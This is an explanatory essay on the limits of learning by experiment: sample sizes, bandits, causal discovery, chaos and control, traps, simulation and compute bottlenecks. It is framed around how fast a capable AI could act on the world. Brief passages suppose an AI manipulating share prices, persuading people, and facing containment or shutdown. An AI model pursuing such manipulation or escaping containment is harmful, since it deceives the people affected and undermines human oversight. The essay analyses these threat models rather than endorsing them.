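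Kohavi and Longbotham also advise analysing only the people a change could have affected. Suppose the shop is changing its checkout page, which only 10 per cent of visitors reach, and half of those buy. A rise from 5 to 6 per cent of all visitors is then a rise from 50 to 60 per cent of those who reach the checkout. Detecting it takes 400 of those people per group, which means 4,000 visitors per group instead of 7,600. For a rise from 5 to 5.1 per cent, the number of visitors needed per group falls from 760,000 to 400,000. The method nearly halves both numbers, but detecting the smaller rise still takes a hundred times as many visitors as detecting the larger one.

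An experimenter may do better by making the effect larger, for instance with a higher dose, since doubling the effect cuts the sample needed to a quarter. But a result at a high dose may not show what a normal dose does.

### Learning while earning

The shop loses sales whenever it shows visitors the worse page, even if it does so to learn. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. An agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and each time it receives a payoff and learns something about the option it chose. Statisticians measure performance by regret, the payoff an agent loses by not always choosing the best option.

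Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that learning has a minimum price here. As *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) states the result, over a long run of T choices an agent must try each inferior option at least about

ln(T) / KL

times. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one trial of the inferior option gives against the hypothesis that it pays as well as the best. The theorem covers strategies that do well whichever option is best, since an agent that always chose the first option would have no regret if that happened to be the right one.

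With purchase rates of 5 and 6 per cent, KL is about 0.00094. Over a million visitors, the shop must show the worse page to about 14,700 of them, losing about 147 sales. Over a billion visitors, the number shown the worse page rises only to about 22,100, because it grows with the logarithm of T. With rates of 5 and 5.1 per cent, about two million of the billion must see the worse page. For only a million visitors, the formula gives 1.3 million, which is more than the total. The formula is exact only in the long run, but this result suggests that the shop could not expect to learn which page is better in time.

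Small differences take many trials to detect, for the same reason as in an A/B test. *Tsallis-INF* (2018) shows that for yes-or-no payoffs near one half, the KL divergence is roughly twice the square of the difference between the options. An agent facing half the difference therefore needs four times as many trials of the inferior option. Each of those trials loses half as much, so the agent's total regret doubles.

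*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that every algorithm has regret at least on the order of √(KT) on some problem with K options and T trials. The proof uses differences of about √(K/T) between the options' average rewards, which are too small to detect in T trials but large enough to add up to that much regret. With ten pages and a million visitors, that is a difference of about a third of a percentage point. Clever allocation can match these lower bounds, at least approximately.

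### Finding out what causes what

An experimenter may want to know which parts of a system affect which others. Among 16 genes, for example, there are 120 pairs, and either gene in a pair might directly influence the other. The experimenter can find out what one gene affects by randomly setting its activity and watching the rest. Doing this for one gene at a time takes 15 experiments in the worst case.

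Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, showed that five experiments are enough if each can randomise several variables independently. One way to do this is to number the genes from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary. The first experiment randomises every gene whose first digit is 1, the second every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two genes differ in at least one digit, so in at least one experiment the experimenter randomises one of them and leaves the other free to respond. A fifth experiment, in which the experimenter only observes, is necessary because gene 15, whose digits are all 1, was randomised in the first four and so could not respond to any other gene. If the experimenter can randomise at most four genes at once, the total rises to seven.

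For 1,000 variables, the count falls from 999 experiments to ten, as it did in the search for the faulty change. But the theorem assumes no hidden common causes and no feedback loops, and living things and economies often have both. It also assumes that each experiment provides enough data to show exactly which variables are related. If the effects are weak, each of the ten experiments could still need a huge sample.

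### Algorithms that choose the next experiment

The programmer's method for unreliable tests is an example of Bayesian experimental design. An agent using this approach starts with a probability for each hypothesis and works out what each available experiment would probably show if that hypothesis were true. It runs the experiment with the highest expected information gain or payoff, updates its probabilities, and repeats.

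Bayesian optimisation uses a similar loop to find the best option instead of the true hypothesis. Suppose an agent wants the strongest alloy and can vary the proportions of several metals. It fits a statistical model to the recipes it has tested, usually one that assumes similar recipes have similar strengths. The model estimates the strength of each untested recipe, with a margin of uncertainty. The agent then scores each recipe, often by its expected improvement on the best result so far, counting any weaker result as zero improvement. If the best strength so far is 100, a recipe with an estimate of 101 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected improvement of 1.1. A recipe with an estimate of 98 and a standard deviation of 10 has an expected improvement of 3.1, so the agent tests that one, even though it will probably be weaker than 100.

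The assumption that similar recipes have similar strength makes large savings possible. If strength jumped unpredictably from one recipe to the next, the agent would learn about only one recipe from each test, and the search would again be like checking lamps.

Working out the best next experiment can take a lot of computing, which is a problem when a decision has to come quickly. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) moves that computing to before the experiment, by training a neural network to choose designs that will be informative over a whole sequence of experiments. During the experiment, the network takes the earlier designs and results and produces the next design in milliseconds. The method outperformed alternatives on several problems. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites several later variants, including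 ALINE and JADAI, which train a system to choose experiments and interpret their results together. Others have trained language models to choose questions, and some automated laboratories use Bayesian optimisation to choose what to make next.

Good design makes better use of each trial, but it can't make up for how little a noisy trial reveals. An AI looking for the one faulty change among a million could find it with 20 reliable tests, while random testing would take hundreds of thousands. If the AI instead wanted to know whether a message persuades one extra person in a thousand, good design might halve the number of people it had to reach, but it would still need hundreds of thousands.

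## What can experiments not reveal?

An experiment measures the world as it is when and where the agent runs it. A plan usually also depends on things that even a perfectly designed experiment may not reveal, such as what will happen next month, how people will behave once they notice what the agent is doing, or the result of an action the agent can take only once.

### Chaos and the pinball argument

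Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits even an unlimited intelligence. Their argument draws on a simplified game of pinball, which Heninger (2023) analyses for AI Impacts. A ball moves without friction among three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and separated by gaps L of 5 cm. The player launches the ball and wants it to keep bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball hits a disk a small distance d to one side of where the player intended. Because the disk is curved, its surface there is tilted by an extra angle of at least d/R. The reflection doubles this angle, so the ball leaves at least 2d/R off course. After crossing the gap to the next disk, it is at least 2Ld/R from its intended path. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

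An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in 12 bounces. The error is then 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Finer instruments would not help much, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

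The predictability horizon is the time after which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run average. If errors grow by a factor g at each step, start at size δ and make the forecast useless at size Δ, the horizon is roughly

N = log(Δ/δ) / log(g) steps.

With Δ at 2 cm, a player who knows the starting position to the width of an atom can predict 11.9 bounces. Measuring 100 times more precisely always adds log(100)/log(5), or 2.9 bounces. A player who gets that extra precision by averaging repeated measurements needs 10,000 times as many measurements.

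An agent that only needs averages, such as how often the ball escapes on each side, can still measure them over thousands of launches. But AI Impacts warns that in some systems the averages may also change chaotically.

### The limit for weather

In pinball, each tenfold improvement in precision lets you predict the same number of extra bounces, until quantum mechanics limits the precision. The atmosphere may be harder to predict, because small eddies change faster than large storms and so small errors grow faster than large ones. In that case, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added four days and each later one added half as much as the one before, no number of improvements could add more than eight days. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) proposes that this kind of error growth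 puts a finite limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, however precise the measurements, and lists published estimates of 7, 10, about 14 and 15 days.

Some estimates of the limit on weather forecasting are longer than two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) cite simulations that put the limit at 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. They then challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For dates throughout 2020, they adjusted the recorded starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjusted forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days on average and kept some skill for 33. But the adjustments relied on the weather that the forecasts were meant to predict, and nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions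 in advance.

It is also unclear how much these forecasts reveal about the atmosphere itself. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models lack the very fast growth of tiny errors seen in physics-based models. They trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They also ran versions of another AI model, Pangu-Weather. The version that advanced 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advanced one hour at a time showed error growth closer to that of a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Vonich and Hakim think tiny errors may matter less to large weather systems than theorists had assumed. For now, two to three weeks is the better supported limit for day-to-day weather, and a month is a disputed possibility.

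### Correcting instead of predicting

The main reply to the chaos argument is that an agent doesn't have to predict a system's behavior if it can keep correcting it. Suppose the pinball player has a camera and a magnet that can nudge the ball in flight. To keep the ball within 1 cm of its planned path at every disk, the player has to bring the error below 2 mm before each bounce. An ordinary camera can measure an error that small, and the player never has to predict where the ball will be 12 bounces later.

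Each bounce makes the range of possible positions five times as wide. To get back to the original range, the player must find out which fifth of the wider range the ball is in, which takes log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits. Over 12 bounces this adds up to 28 bits, as many as a player would need at the start to predict all 12. But the controlling player can collect the bits a few at a time with a crude instrument. To predict 1,000 bounces, a single measurement at the start would have to be accurate to one part in a number with 699 digits, while the controlling player would still need only 2.3 bits per bounce from the camera.

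Control theorists have proved a general version of this, the data-rate theorem. If small deviations from the desired state grow by factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on in different directions, the controller needs at least

R = Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step,

counting only the directions in which deviations grow. A system with growth factors of 5 and 2, and a third direction in which deviations halve by themselves, requires 3.3 bits per step. The system's motion adds R bits of uncertainty at each step, and an observation can't remove more bits than it contains. With less information than this, the deviations eventually grow without limit, however clever the controller.

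The classical theorem assumes perfect measurements that reach the controller over a limited communication link. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* that the same minimum applies when the sensors, rather than the link, limit the information. Meeting this minimum may not be enough, because a controller can have little uncertainty in bits and still face occasional large errors. Their theorem covers linear systems, in which deviations grow by the same factor whatever their size. A chaotic system behaves roughly this way close to a chosen path. *Exponential state estimation, entropy and Lyapunov exponents* (2016) derives a similar minimum for tracking a system without controlling it, using the system's Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small differences grow.

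Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, express the value of looking in another way:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

A controller that observes a system first can remove at most ΔH_open + I(X;C) bits of uncertainty about the system's state, where ΔH_open is the most it can remove without observing and I(X;C) is the number of bits it gains by observing. Suppose somebody has tossed a coin and covered it, and a controller wants it to show heads but can only turn it over or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't do better than chance. Looking gives it one bit, which is enough to remove the one bit of uncertainty. But if the controller could swap the coin for another placed heads up, it wouldn't need to look. Similarly, vibration can keep a double pendulum upright without anyone measuring the pendulum. Some unpredictable systems can therefore be controlled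 with no information about their current state.

### Small pushes

Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) pointed out in *Controlling Chaos* that a chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating motions, all of them unstable. A controller can choose one, wait until the system comes close to it, and then keep the system there with small pushes. The controller doesn't need the system's equations, because it can record the system's behaviour to learn where the repeating motions are and how the system responds near them.

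For example, suppose x is an insect population as a fraction of the maximum its habitat can hold, and it changes to 4x(1 − x) in each generation. A population of exactly 0.75 stays the same, but any small deviation from 0.75 doubles each generation. A population of 0.752 goes to 0.746, 0.758 and 0.734, and soon varies over the whole range from 0 to 1. Predicting it 30 generations ahead would require a measurement about a billion times more precise than the forecast. Suppose a manager can change the multiplier of 4 by up to 0.05, perhaps by adjusting the food supply. When the population is 0.752, she raises the multiplier to 4.0215, and the next generation is 0.75. She needs one bit of information about the population per generation to keep it there.

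She can do this only when the population is already within about 0.0047 of 0.75, and she must wait about 290 generations on average for it to get that close. If her pushes could be only a tenth as large, she would wait about 2,900. Ott and colleagues found the same trade-off in a more complicated system, where the average wait grew as a power of the factor by which the force was reduced. They also found that noise occasionally knocked the system away from the chosen motion, and it then wandered until it came close again, so the method fails if this happens often.

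*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006) lists successful experiments on mechanical systems, lasers, heart tissue and chemical reactions. It also describes how NASA sent a probe past a comet in 1985. The probe was already in space and had little fuel left, but its motion under the gravity of the Earth and Moon was chaotic, so small thrusts were enough to redirect it.

An agent may only need to keep a system out of an unwanted region, rather than hold it to a particular motion. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) describes a method for doing this. In a simplified model of a moving fluid, pushes of up to 0.055 were enough despite random disturbances of up to 0.080.

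Heninger notes that professional pinball players do something similar. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores well and brings it back, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the board. He takes this to show that chaos puts a ceiling on skill and that players have to work around it. But it also shows that a limit of 12 bounces is a poor guide to the score a player can reach, because the player can act again whenever the ball returns.

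### What control requires

Control requires continuing access to the system. If the pinball player's camera fails for three bounces, a 2 mm error grows to 25 cm. AI Impacts says that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but that they would have to adjust their actions daily as new uncertainties grew. An AI that started a chain of events and then lost contact with it would have to rely on prediction again.

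The controller also has to respond quickly. If the player's magnet acts one bounce late, the camera has to measure to 0.4 mm instead of 2 mm. If the magnet acts ten bounces late, the camera has to measure to about the width of two atoms. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) presents a method for systems that change as fast as the controller can respond, or faster. The method calculates each push one or more cycles in advance, but each cycle of delay brings back some of the need to predict.

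Pushes on a system have to be strong enough and reach the right place. Dubé and Després, in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, give the objection that the mathematician John von Neumann was wrong to think that small, well-placed pushes could steady every unstable motion. Often a small push only turns one chaotic motion into another.

A simulated tropical cyclone shows the combined effect of these demands. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that removed water vapour from the air just above the sea once an hour for three days. The controller used forecasts only one hour ahead and had to estimate the storm's state from imperfect observations. The storm weakened in all but the most restricted of six trials. Some of the successful interventions may have needed to cover less than 1,000 square kilometres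 at a time, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the sea.

The controller did not need a forecast of where the storm would be in a week, but it had fresh measurements of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km and could act anywhere within 500 km of the storm's centre. It also had to remove enough vapour to match a 25 to 50 per cent cut in evaporation from the sea. Sawada and colleagues don't claim that anyone could do this to a real cyclone.

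The storm simulation did not include an opponent. Suppose an AI wants to keep a company's share price high and can intervene once a day, while a trader who thinks the price is too high can sell every minute. The effect of each intervention then lasts only until the trader responds. An opponent can also act at random. If a guard rolls an eight-sided die each night to choose his patrol route, an agent that wants to avoid him needs three new bits of information every night to know his route. It can get them by seeing the die or the guard, but not from any record of earlier nights.

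The reply refutes the general claim that an agent can't control what it can't predict, but it doesn't show that an AI could control any particular system. That depends on whether the AI can keep observing and acting faster than errors grow and opponents respond. Inside a computer network, an AI may well be faster than its opponents, but people may be able to take away that advantage, which matters for containment.

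### Experiments the agent cannot survive

A trap is an outcome that an agent cannot undo, so it can't learn from the result and try again. Theories of learning often exclude traps by assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examined what happens without that assumption.

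Cohen and colleagues considered agents that are sure to approach the best possible performance in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never rule out that some untested course of action leads to something better, so it has to keep trying everything. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed within 100 attempts and a more than 99 per cent chance within 500. The researchers proved that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or eventually become impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried.

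The theorem assumes that the environment offers no way to keep getting nearly the highest possible reward for ever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also defines success as eventually doing as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up. This standard is demanding, but an agent stuck in a trap still meets it. A more cautious agent can survive by leaving some actions untested, but it will never find out whether it missed something better.

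Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, calling on the mentor more often when it expects to gain more information. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops calling on it. This works because the mentor may already know things the agent could not safely learn for itself. An agent might also learn about a trap from a simulation, from other agents that fell into it, or by risking a copy of itself. Risking a copy does not help if one failure harms every copy. For example, a test could lead the people watching an AI to shut down all its copies.

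### Events that happen once

An agent can rehearse for an event that will happen only once, but even a perfect rehearsal record gives limited assurance. If 100 independent rehearsals all succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent, since a plan that fails that often has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 rehearsals without a failure. Both figures assume that the real event will be just like the rehearsals.

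AI weather models typically learn from about 40 years of records, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that the models do poorly at forecasting extremes that those records don't contain. But the researchers also cite evidence that the models can learn about an event from similar ones in other regions. An event that is new to one region may therefore have a useful precedent in another, if the same causes are at work.

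### Results that expire

An experiment's result can go out of date before the agent uses it. Suppose a shop measures the share of visitors who buy something, with an error of about one percentage point each day. If the true share never changes, averaging 100 days of measurements reduces the error to 0.1 points. But if the true share drifts up or down at random by about 0.1 points a day, averaging all 100 days gives an error of 0.58 points, because the oldest measurements are out of date. The shop's best simple average uses only about the last 17 days and has an error of 0.33 points.

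Collecting more data each day helps less than usual, because halving the error takes about 16 times as many visitors rather than four times as many. The shop also has to keep measuring for as long as it needs the answer. Cohen and colleagues say that changing environments are a particular problem for simple strategies that gradually reduce random exploration. An agent that stops testing once it is confident may not notice that its knowledge is out of date.

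### People who respond

An experiment can change people's behaviour, but the experimenter can sometimes learn how. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a main road and a side road after reading a traffic forecast. If the forecast is p cars on the main road, 900 − p/2 drivers take that road. When the forecast is 400, 700 drivers take it, and when the forecast is 700, only 550 do, so both forecasts are wrong. When the forecast is 600, 600 drivers take it. The forecaster could find this figure by trying different forecasts on different days, as long as drivers keep responding in the same way.

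That condition fails when people notice the experiment and have a reason to thwart it, for instance by changing the locks after someone has tested the doors. Carrying out the plan may also reveal what the experimenter has learned. A method of persuasion that works on the first thousand people may fail once they have warned everyone else.

AI Impacts suggests that chaos in the brain also makes people harder to manipulate. In many networks of neurons, small differences grow substantially in less than a second, so the chaotic activity in even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could plan a conversation word for word in advance, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could persuade someone, because it could adjust to each reply. The other person can also end the conversation or ask a friend for advice, which interrupts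 this feedback. The section on online platforms covers measurements of how predictable people are in practice.

### Results that do not carry over

In the hospital example from the first section, the drug raised the recovery rate by four percentage points among mild cases and ten among severe ones, or seven on average in a trial with equal numbers of each. In a hospital where nine patients in ten are mild cases, the expected gain is 4.6 points, and where nine in ten are severe, it is 9.4. An agent that knows the mix of patients can adjust the estimate without another trial. But if patients at the new hospital also take a medicine that nobody in the trial took, and it interferes with the drug, the trial provides no information about the interference.

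A result from one setting can fail to hold in another, even when the two look very similar. Vonich and Hakim tuned starting conditions for the weather model GraphCast, then used them in another model, Pangu-Weather. The tuned conditions reduced the error of four-day forecasts by 62 per cent in GraphCast but only 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather. They conclude that the tuning had partly corrected errors in the weather records and partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Some of the gap may also be because Pangu-Weather works at a different resolution and could use only some of the tuned data.

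Simulated experiments are cheap and safe, but their results may not hold in the real setting. Sawada and colleagues used the same weather model to generate the cyclone and to forecast it, so they didn't test the controller on a storm that behaved differently from its model. An agent can reduce the risk by testing in several different simulations and then, if it has access, on a small scale in the real setting.

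The table sets out what experiments can do about each kind of limit, including the simpler ones from the first section.

| Kind of limit | What experiments can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A fact nobody has measured | Reveal it, often with one test | Nothing, unless all traces of it are gone |
| Noise in repeated events | Measure the average as precisely as the number of trials allows | The next single outcome |
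| Chaos | Reveal the rules and often the long-run averages | The exact state beyond the horizon, unless the agent can keep measuring and correcting |
| Traps | Reveal some dangers through simulations, expendable copies or the experience of others | Whatever the agent could learn only by falling in |
| Events that happen once | Estimate the chances from rehearsals and similar events | The outcome itself, and whether the resemblance holds |
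| Drifting conditions | Give an estimate that the agent has to keep renewing | How conditions will change before the agent acts |
| People who respond | Reveal how people respond, if they do so consistently | What people will do once they notice and adapt |
| A different setting | Measure the effect of differences that the experiment includes | The effect of differences that it leaves out |

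## How far can better thinking make up for slow experiments?

Even when an experiment can reveal what an agent needs to know, the agent may have to wait for the result. Faster thinking by the researchers doesn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. An AI that thought thousands of times faster than people would spend most of its time waiting for results like these, unless its thinking let it rely on fewer or quicker experiments.

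### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a project takes ten years, six spent thinking and four spent waiting for experiments. If the thinking took no time, the project would still take four years, so it would be only 2.5 times faster. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of it spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse only cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

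If the agent also needs only a sixth as many experiments, and the waiting shrinks in proportion, the project takes eight months and is 15 times faster. In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the original time, thinking becomes s times faster and the waiting becomes k times shorter, then

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − w)/s + w/k].

The table gives the speed-up for the ten-year project, where w is 0.4.

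| Thinking speed | Same waiting | Half the waiting | A sixth | A twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 2.2 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 times faster | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 | 48.5 |
| Instantaneous | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 50 |

Needing fewer experiments doesn't always shorten the wait, because the wait depends on the longest chain of experiments in which each needs the result of the one before. If the four years consist of 24 two-month experiments run one after another, an agent that needs only four of them waits eight months. But if they consist of four year-long rounds of six simultaneous experiments, an agent that needs one experiment from each round still waits four years.

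### Ways to wait less

An agent with enough equipment can shorten the chain by running more tests at once. In the earlier example of a program with one faulty change among 1,000, a programmer who tests one version at a time needs ten rounds. If she can run nine tests at once, each round narrows the candidates to a tenth, and she finishes in three rounds with 27 tests. With 62 tests she could finish in two rounds, and with 999 in one. The time saved is worth the extra tests only if each test takes few resources.

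Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest replacing one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. For example, if seven tests are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is right 97 per cent of the time. This works only if the tests make their mistakes independently. If a drug cures mice but not people, every trial on mice will be misleading in the same way, so running more of them won't help.

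Old data can sometimes take the place of a new experiment. Astronomers photographed the solar eclipse of 1919 to check Einstein's prediction of how much the sun's gravity bends starlight, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could already tell he was right. His theory explained a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, of 43 seconds of arc per century, that Newton's theory could not. An earlier version of Einstein's theory gave only 18 seconds and predicted about half the correct bending of starlight. The records of Mercury's orbit therefore favoured the final version over the earlier one. Einstein's reasoning made the eclipse expedition less necessary, but it relied on more than a century of astronomical measurements.

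In the other historical example, the Human Genome Project, researchers sped up measurement instead of avoiding it. Planners expected the project to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. But they still had to read the sequence, because nobody could have deduced it. They also had to develop the better equipment first, and the whole project took only 13 per cent less time than planned.

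An agent can also skip a test by building something that works whatever the answer is. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites designed to work with or without Einstein's correction to their clocks. Covering every possibility is practical when there are two, but much harder when there are thousands.

People already think more when experiments cost more. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that software engineers test constantly and fix what breaks, while the designers of space probes spend years getting the design right before launch. But the designers also test components on the ground, so a probe that works the first time in space depends on many earlier experiments.

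### How long have new technologies taken?

*Contra EY*, a 2022 online essay by Sokolsky, responds to a scenario in which an AI designs a molecular weapon that works without any testing. Sokolsky objects that new technologies have needed decades of trial and error. The essay accepts that people sometimes build things quickly. Moderna made the first batch of its covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but only because of earlier work on messenger RNA vaccines, which took 36 years to get from the first laboratory synthesis to mass production. Sokolsky also counts 63 years from an early working submarine to the first one that sank a warship, and about 30 years each for LED lighting and digital photography. By this argument, an AI that depended on people to carry out its experiments would also need decades.

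These figures measure how long each technology took to arrive, which may be much longer than the necessary experiments took. A reply posted under the essay points out that for some of that time, few people were working on the problem or they were waiting for better materials. The figures also depend heavily on the starting date. Sokolsky counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb.

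The covid vaccine is better evidence that experiments can delay a project. Moderna had a first batch within 45 days, but its main trial did not produce results until November 2020, because the researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Faster thinking about the vaccine's design could have saved a few weeks at most. It might have led to a quicker kind of trial, such as deliberately infecting volunteers, but that would have needed permission.

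Manufacturing can impose a similar delay. According to a comment quoted in *Contra EY*, making an advanced computer chip takes 14 to 24 weeks, so a designer who has to examine one batch before planning the next gets between two and four attempts a year. The essay also cites an estimate that the amount of research needed to keep chips improving at a constant rate has risen 18-fold since 1971. More thinking about the same problem may bring less and less progress, although the estimate does not separate thinking from experiments.

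### When a simulation can replace an experiment

An agent could avoid some delays by testing its designs in simulation. But by the data-processing inequality from the first section, a simulation can't supply information about the world that is missing from its rules and settings. It can therefore relieve a computation limit but not an information limit.

A simulation can replace an experiment if the agent knows the relevant rules and starting conditions, has enough computing power, and doesn't need more accuracy than the simulation provides. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AI systems sometimes learn to control robots entirely in simulation. Engineers understand the mechanics of a robot's limbs well, and small errors in the simulation may do little harm because the robot can correct its movements as it goes.

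Chemists know that the Schrödinger equation governs how electrons behave in ordinary matter, but solving it exactly often takes too much computation. Storing an exact description of N electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction takes about 10³ᴺ numbers. That is 10³⁰ numbers for the ten electrons in a water molecule, and 10⁸⁴ for the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

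Physicists use approximations instead, which can be fast but wrong. With one common method, the calculated band gap of silicon (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current) is about half the measured value. Slower methods come closer. A more intelligent agent might well find better approximations, since nobody has shown that the current ones are the best possible. But even with an exact solution for pure silicon, the agent would not know how well a particular piece conducts electricity. Two phosphorus atoms for every ten million silicon atoms can raise the conductivity more than a hundred-thousandfold, so the agent has to find out what is in the piece.

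An inaccurate simulation can still greatly reduce the number of experiments needed by narrowing down what to test. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 candidate materials would work. A laboratory that tests them in random order needs 91 tests on average to find one that works. Now suppose that a simulation selects 90 per cent of the good materials and 10 per cent of the bad ones, which makes nine good materials and 99 bad ones. If the laboratory tests only these, it needs about 11 tests on average, roughly an eighth as many, even though most of the selected materials would not work.

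### AlphaFold and the measurements behind it

AlphaFold, a program made by Google DeepMind, gives some support to both sides. It predicts the folded shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 the second version predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists can now often look up a shape they would once have had to measure. *Contra EY* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that he has heard less from them since AlphaFold.

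DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured over roughly half a century. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two building blocks tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives because it has less of this evidence.

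AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures to predict new ones, instead of solving the equations of physics, which would have taken too much computation. Measuring those structures took a great deal of laboratory work, but each one now supports more than a thousand predictions. An agent could hope to save experimental work in the same way wherever it has many measurements of similar cases, as biologists had for proteins.

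Sokolsky listed several things that AlphaFold could not do in 2022, such as predict how proteins fit together or how they bind to metals and other small molecules. Sokolsky thought an AI would probably need decades of laboratory experiments to fill the remaining gaps. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can make many of these predictions. Progress was much faster than Sokolsky expected, but it came in an area where databases already held measured examples. Knowing a protein's shape is also only a step towards knowing what it will do in a living body, and researchers still rely on experiments to learn that.

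### Can thinking replace computing power in AI research?

Researchers who want to improve AI systems often test an idea by training a small model with it, which requires computer chips. Even if AI systems took over the thinking, a shortage of chips might limit progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily thinking can replace computing power in this work. They model research effort as

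F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the labour of human or AI researchers, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a company replaces one with the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, the company raises its ratio of computing power to labour by σ per cent.

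If computing power is fixed, research effort has a ceiling when σ is below 1, however much labour the company adds, but no ceiling when σ is above 1. When σ is ½, the formula has the same form as the one for waiting time. With γ at 0.4, a hundred times as much labour raises research effort only 2.5-fold if σ is ½, but 41-fold if σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate of σ was 2.58. But the largest AI models also grew, so an experiment at close to their scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate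 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

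Which calculation is closer to the truth depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from models a thousandth of full size carry over to the largest models, a company can run a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-size test. If AIs found a way to learn as much from models a tenth of that size, the company could run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that AIs would be no better than human researchers at learning from small experiments.

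More recent work has not resolved the disagreement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They take the limited data to suggest that AI could not set off an explosive acceleration through better software alone if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But they think it is unclear whether experiments need to grow this way. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI systems sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. A lab could use such predictions to skip experiments that would probably fail.

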